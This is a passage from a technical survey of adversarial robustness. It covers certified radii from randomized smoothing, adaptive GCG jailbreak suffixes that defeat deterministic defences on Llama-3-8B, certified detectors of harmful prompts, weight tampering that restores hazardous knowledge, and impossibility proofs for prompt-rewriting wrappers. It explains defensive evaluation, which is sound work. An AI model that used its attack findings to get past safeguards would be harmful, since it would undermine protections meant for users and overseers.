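| 1,000 of 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.993 | 1.23 |

In the first row, the cautious estimate gives a radius about 15% smaller than the raw share does. Using ten times as many copies recovers most of that loss but takes ten times the computation. The raw share is unsafe because, as the last row shows, 1,000 agreeing copies would be taken as proof that no change of any size could alter the answer.

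More noise can either enlarge or shrink the radius. Doubling σ to 1 doubles the radius if p stays the same, but the extra noise also hides more of the picture, which can lower p. If p fell to 0.8, the radius would be 0.84, less than before. Designers therefore usually train the classifier on noisy pictures to keep p high.

### What the radius covers

An ℓ2 radius of 0.99 is nearly twice the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, but it does not carry over well to other distances. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by ε gives an ℓ2 length of about 55ε, so the radius covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.018, below their ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. Rotations and sideways shifts usually lie far outside the radius, as do most patches.

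The choice of noise determines which distance the certificate uses. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, gives an ℓ1 radius of

R = b · ln[1 / (2(1 − p))]

where b sets the amount of noise. With b = 0.5 and p = 0.976 the radius is about 1.5, far short of the ℓ1 limit of 12 that Maini and colleagues used. Designers thus still have to choose an attack set, although they no longer have to find the attacks in it.

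### Strong attacks on language-model defences

Chen and colleagues bounded the robustness of language models from above and below. For the upper bound, they strengthened GCG, the search for harmful suffixes, and ran it on 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. They tested four deterministic defences, which always treat the same prompt the same way. One filters out improbable text, and the other three add safety instructions or examples to the prompt. Chen and colleagues also tested defences that randomly replace or mask some of the words and then use a text diffusion model to fill them in again.

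The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3-8B. The middle column comes from a search run against the undefended model alone, and the last column from a search run against the whole defended system.

| Defence | Suffix built for the undefended model | Suffix built for the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal examples in the prompt (ICD) | 100% | 0% |
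| Safety reminder | 98% | 0% |
| Optimised safety text (PAT) | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking | 100% | 80% |

Results for the other two models were similar. The highest refusal rate for any deterministic defence against the full attack was 2%. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and did not judge whether the answers were harmful.

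Small faults in the search could have led an evaluator to report over 90% robustness for a defence that had almost none. Under a shorter search of 100 steps, attacks on the model with the text filter succeeded 88% of the time. The rate fell to 8% when the search ignored the filter, and to 9% when the software split the text into tokens differently in the search than in the final test.

Chen and colleagues do not believe the random defences' figures of around 80% either. An attacker who can add 20 tokens has room to change what a request appears to mean, so a detector of harmful requests should be easy to fool. They think the randomness mostly obstructs the search for a successful attack, as it did for image defences. Without a stronger attack, only a lower bound can show how much of the 80% is real.

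### Certifying a detector of harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues certify a detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful, rather than a language model's answers. The smoothed detector averages the scores of noisy copies of a prompt, where 1 means harmful, and raises an alarm if the average reaches a threshold τ. The certificate is a number of tokens, and an attacker who replaces that many or fewer cannot bring a harmful prompt's score below the threshold.

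As with pictures, the proof uses the worst detector that fits the measured score, p. Chen and colleagues show that finding this detector is a form of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing a bag. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is its probability when the noise starts from the original prompt, and its value is its probability when the noise starts from the attacked prompt. The total weight packed must equal p, the detector's average score on the original prompt. The total value, its average score on the attacked prompt, must be as low as possible. The solution is to sort the items by value per unit of weight and pack those with the lowest ratio first.

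Masking shows how this works. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability β, and the attacker has replaced d tokens. If the noise masks all d of them, the original and attacked prompts can produce exactly the same noisy text. This happens with probability β^d. If any of the d tokens stays visible, the noisy text reveals which prompt it came from. The worst detector raises its alarms first on texts that only the original prompt can produce, because these contribute nothing to the attacked prompt's score. They account for a share 1 − β^d, so the attacked prompt's score is at least

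p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and d = 2 replaced tokens, β^d is 0.01. If a detector's average score on the original prompt is p = 0.995, its average score on the attacked prompt must be at least 0.005. To certify d replaced tokens, p must be at least 1 − β^d + τ.

A score of 0.005 is useful only if the threshold is lower. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, which raises an alarm when about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. At this threshold, certifying one token requires p of at least 0.90005, two tokens 0.99005 and four tokens 0.99995. Five would require a score above 1, so masking can certify at most four tokens at β = 0.1, however good the detector. At a threshold of 0.1, even one token would require a score of exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish, and the average radius in their calculations fell to zero.

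The low threshold makes false alarms a serious concern, since a harmless prompt must look harmless in nearly every noisy copy to avoid being flagged. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a standard conversation test, but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. A developer would need that figure before using such a detector.

### How small the certified changes are

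A detector built on GPT-4o with random replacement had the largest average radius for changes anywhere in the prompt, at 2.02 tokens. The average for Llama-3-8B was 1.54 with replacement and 1.82 with masking, and for Vicuna-7B, the weakest model, it was about 1. The certificates cover only substitutions, but an attacker can usually insert and delete tokens too.

A second test imitated attacks that add a suffix. It kept roughly the first ten tokens of each prompt free of noise, added padding at the end, and let the attacker replace tokens anywhere after them. With β = 0.25, the average certified radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens with replacement and 6.57 with masking. By the formula above, masking could certify at most seven tokens. The attacks in the same study used 20. The attacker in this test also could not change the opening words, which probably carry much of the meaning in short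 requests.

These bounds also rest on sampling. Each used a million noisy copies and a 99% confidence limit that applied to only one prompt. If each of the 50 limits had an independent 1% chance of being too high, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was too high.

The radii are small partly because a few words can change what a request means. If someone replaces the words that make a request dangerous, the detector ought to change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could replace in each prompt before its harmful meaning might disappear, and got an average of 2.12. The 2.02 tokens certified for GPT-4o are close to that limit.

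The gap is wide on longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B rose only to 6.62. Most of the gap comes from using noise that treats all words alike. Better arithmetic would not close it, because Chen and colleagues prove that a larger radius cannot be certified from a single average score without more information about the detector. They suggest also using the detector's scores on several related prompts.

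A certified radius can even be infinite and still provide almost no protection. In the suffix test, setting β to 1 replaces or masks everything after the opening tokens. The detector then reads only those tokens, so no change after them can affect its output. But a short addition could still turn a harmless opening into a harmful request, which the detector would miss.

A certified detector does not make the whole system safe. It may miss a harmful prompt that no one has altered, and the certificate does not cover what the language model will write.

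### Tampering as a conservative estimate

When no certificate is available, evaluators can test a model under conditions harsher than those they expect, much as engineers design a building to carry several times its intended load. Che proposes tampering with a language model's weights as such a test. If the model's safeguards survive this, they will probably also survive an unfamiliar prompt.

Fine-tuning nearly always restored at least as much hazardous knowledge as the input attacks, one of which was secret. The input attacks played no part in building the defences, so they are reasonable stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing with fine-tuning also takes little compute, because each run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

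Milder kinds of tampering did less damage but were better predictors of how well input attacks would work. Success from changing the model's activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it on harmless text tended to rise and fall with success from input attacks. Fine-tuning on hazardous text restored so much knowledge in almost every version of the model that it was less useful for telling which versions were weaker. Che also fitted a statistical model to predict the damage from the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual damage was modestly higher when some were tampering attacks (0.83) than when all four were input attacks (0.77).

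However, the estimate is not a lower bound on robustness in the sense of the inequality, because a certificate has to hold for every attack in the set. This comparison had exceptions in one of the 65 model versions for the known attacks and in five for the secret one, and nothing guarantees that a few steps of fine-tuning do at least as much damage as any possible prompt. On nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply, fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than input attacks, but the sample was too small to show whether the two kinds of damage were correlated.

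The estimate can also be far too pessimistic. A version with circuit breakers answered 26% of the hazardous biology questions correctly before any attack, close to guessing. The best input attack raised this only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. If the developer keeps the weights private, the 66% figure may greatly exaggerate the danger, though it is still useful as a warning that the knowledge remains in the model and a better prompt might extract it. For a model with public weights, the figure measures the threat directly.

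### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Certificates prove a minimum level of robustness for a particular model, while other proofs limit how robust any model can be. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) calculates the smallest loss under attack that any classifier could achieve on a given set of examples. Despite the title, the lower bounds are on this loss, so they set an upper limit on robustness.

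The reasoning resembles Tramèr and Boneh's proof that some attacks are mutually exclusive. If an attacker can turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same picture, a classifier cannot get both right. For each picture, let q be the lowest probability the classifier gives the correct label under attack. For any group of pictures with different labels that an attacker can make identical, the values of q add up to at most 1. The best possible classifier has the values of q that give the lowest average loss within these limits.

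Suppose an attacker can make one cat picture identical to either of two dog pictures. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is one third, which it reaches by getting the cat wrong and both dogs right, with q set to 0 for the cat and 1 for each dog.

Most networks train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln(q), which is infinite when q is 0, so a classifier can no longer minimize its average loss by setting q to 0 for the cat. The lowest average loss is about 0.64, with q at 1/3 for the cat and 2/3 for each dog. Earlier methods for calculating such bounds handled only the error rate. The error rate of one third is also a valid lower bound on the cross-entropy loss, but it is much weaker than the 0.64 that the new method calculates directly.

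The result holds for any classifier. It assumes that the attacker can move each input at most a fixed distance and that doing so doesn't change the correct label. In practice the calculation uses a finite sample, so the bound applies to that sample and only approximates the bound for all pictures. García Trillos and García Trillos tested it on 60 points in three overlapping groups. As the attacker's allowance grew, the bound rose until even the best classifier could only guess among the three groups. The bound is zero if no two examples with different labels are close enough for an attacker to make them identical. Any failures then come from the model or its training, not from the task.

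### Limits on rewriting prompts

A common defence against prompt injection is a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the language model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, so every prompt scores strictly below a chosen harm threshold after rewriting.

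The proof also assumes that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, that the space of prompts is connected (one can get from any prompt to any other without a jump), and that the harm score changes smoothly along the way.

A line of prompts numbered from 0 to 1 shows why. Let each prompt's harm score equal its number, and let the threshold be 0.5. The wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged. That prompt's score is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

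The same example shows that this may matter little. A wrapper could replace every prompt x above 0.5 with 1 − x, turning 0.9 into 0.1. It would be continuous, leave safe prompts alone and make every prompt safe except the one at exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is harmless if answers at the threshold are harmless, and a cautious developer could set the threshold so that they are.

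They also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe when the harm score rises steeply at the boundary but changes only slowly in the direction in which the wrapper moves prompts. They checked this on a grid of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a simulated wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest. The theorem predicted that at least three grid cells would stay unsafe, and 68 of 82 did. But a wrapper that moves prompts in that direction would be a poor choice anyway. Another simulated wrapper, which could jump up to eight grid cells, left no unsafe cells. The theorem does not apply to that wrapper because it was not continuous.

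Continuity is the most doubtful assumption, because small changes in wording can abruptly change a model's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a second result for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback, since the wrapper is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts. In practice, it mainly means that any record of attacks has to come from the prompts before they are rewritten.

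A computer has checked the proofs, so the logic is very probably sound, but the check cannot show that real wrappers meet the assumptions. The theorem also does not cover many of the safeguards discussed so far, including filters that simply reject a prompt, classifiers that check answers, training that changes the model, and systems such as CaMeL that keep untrusted text away from decisions about actions.

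Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a broad class of safeguards meant to slow harmful fine-tuning of models with public weights cannot guarantee security, because an attacker who knows enough can restore the original fine-tuning speed with modest overhead.
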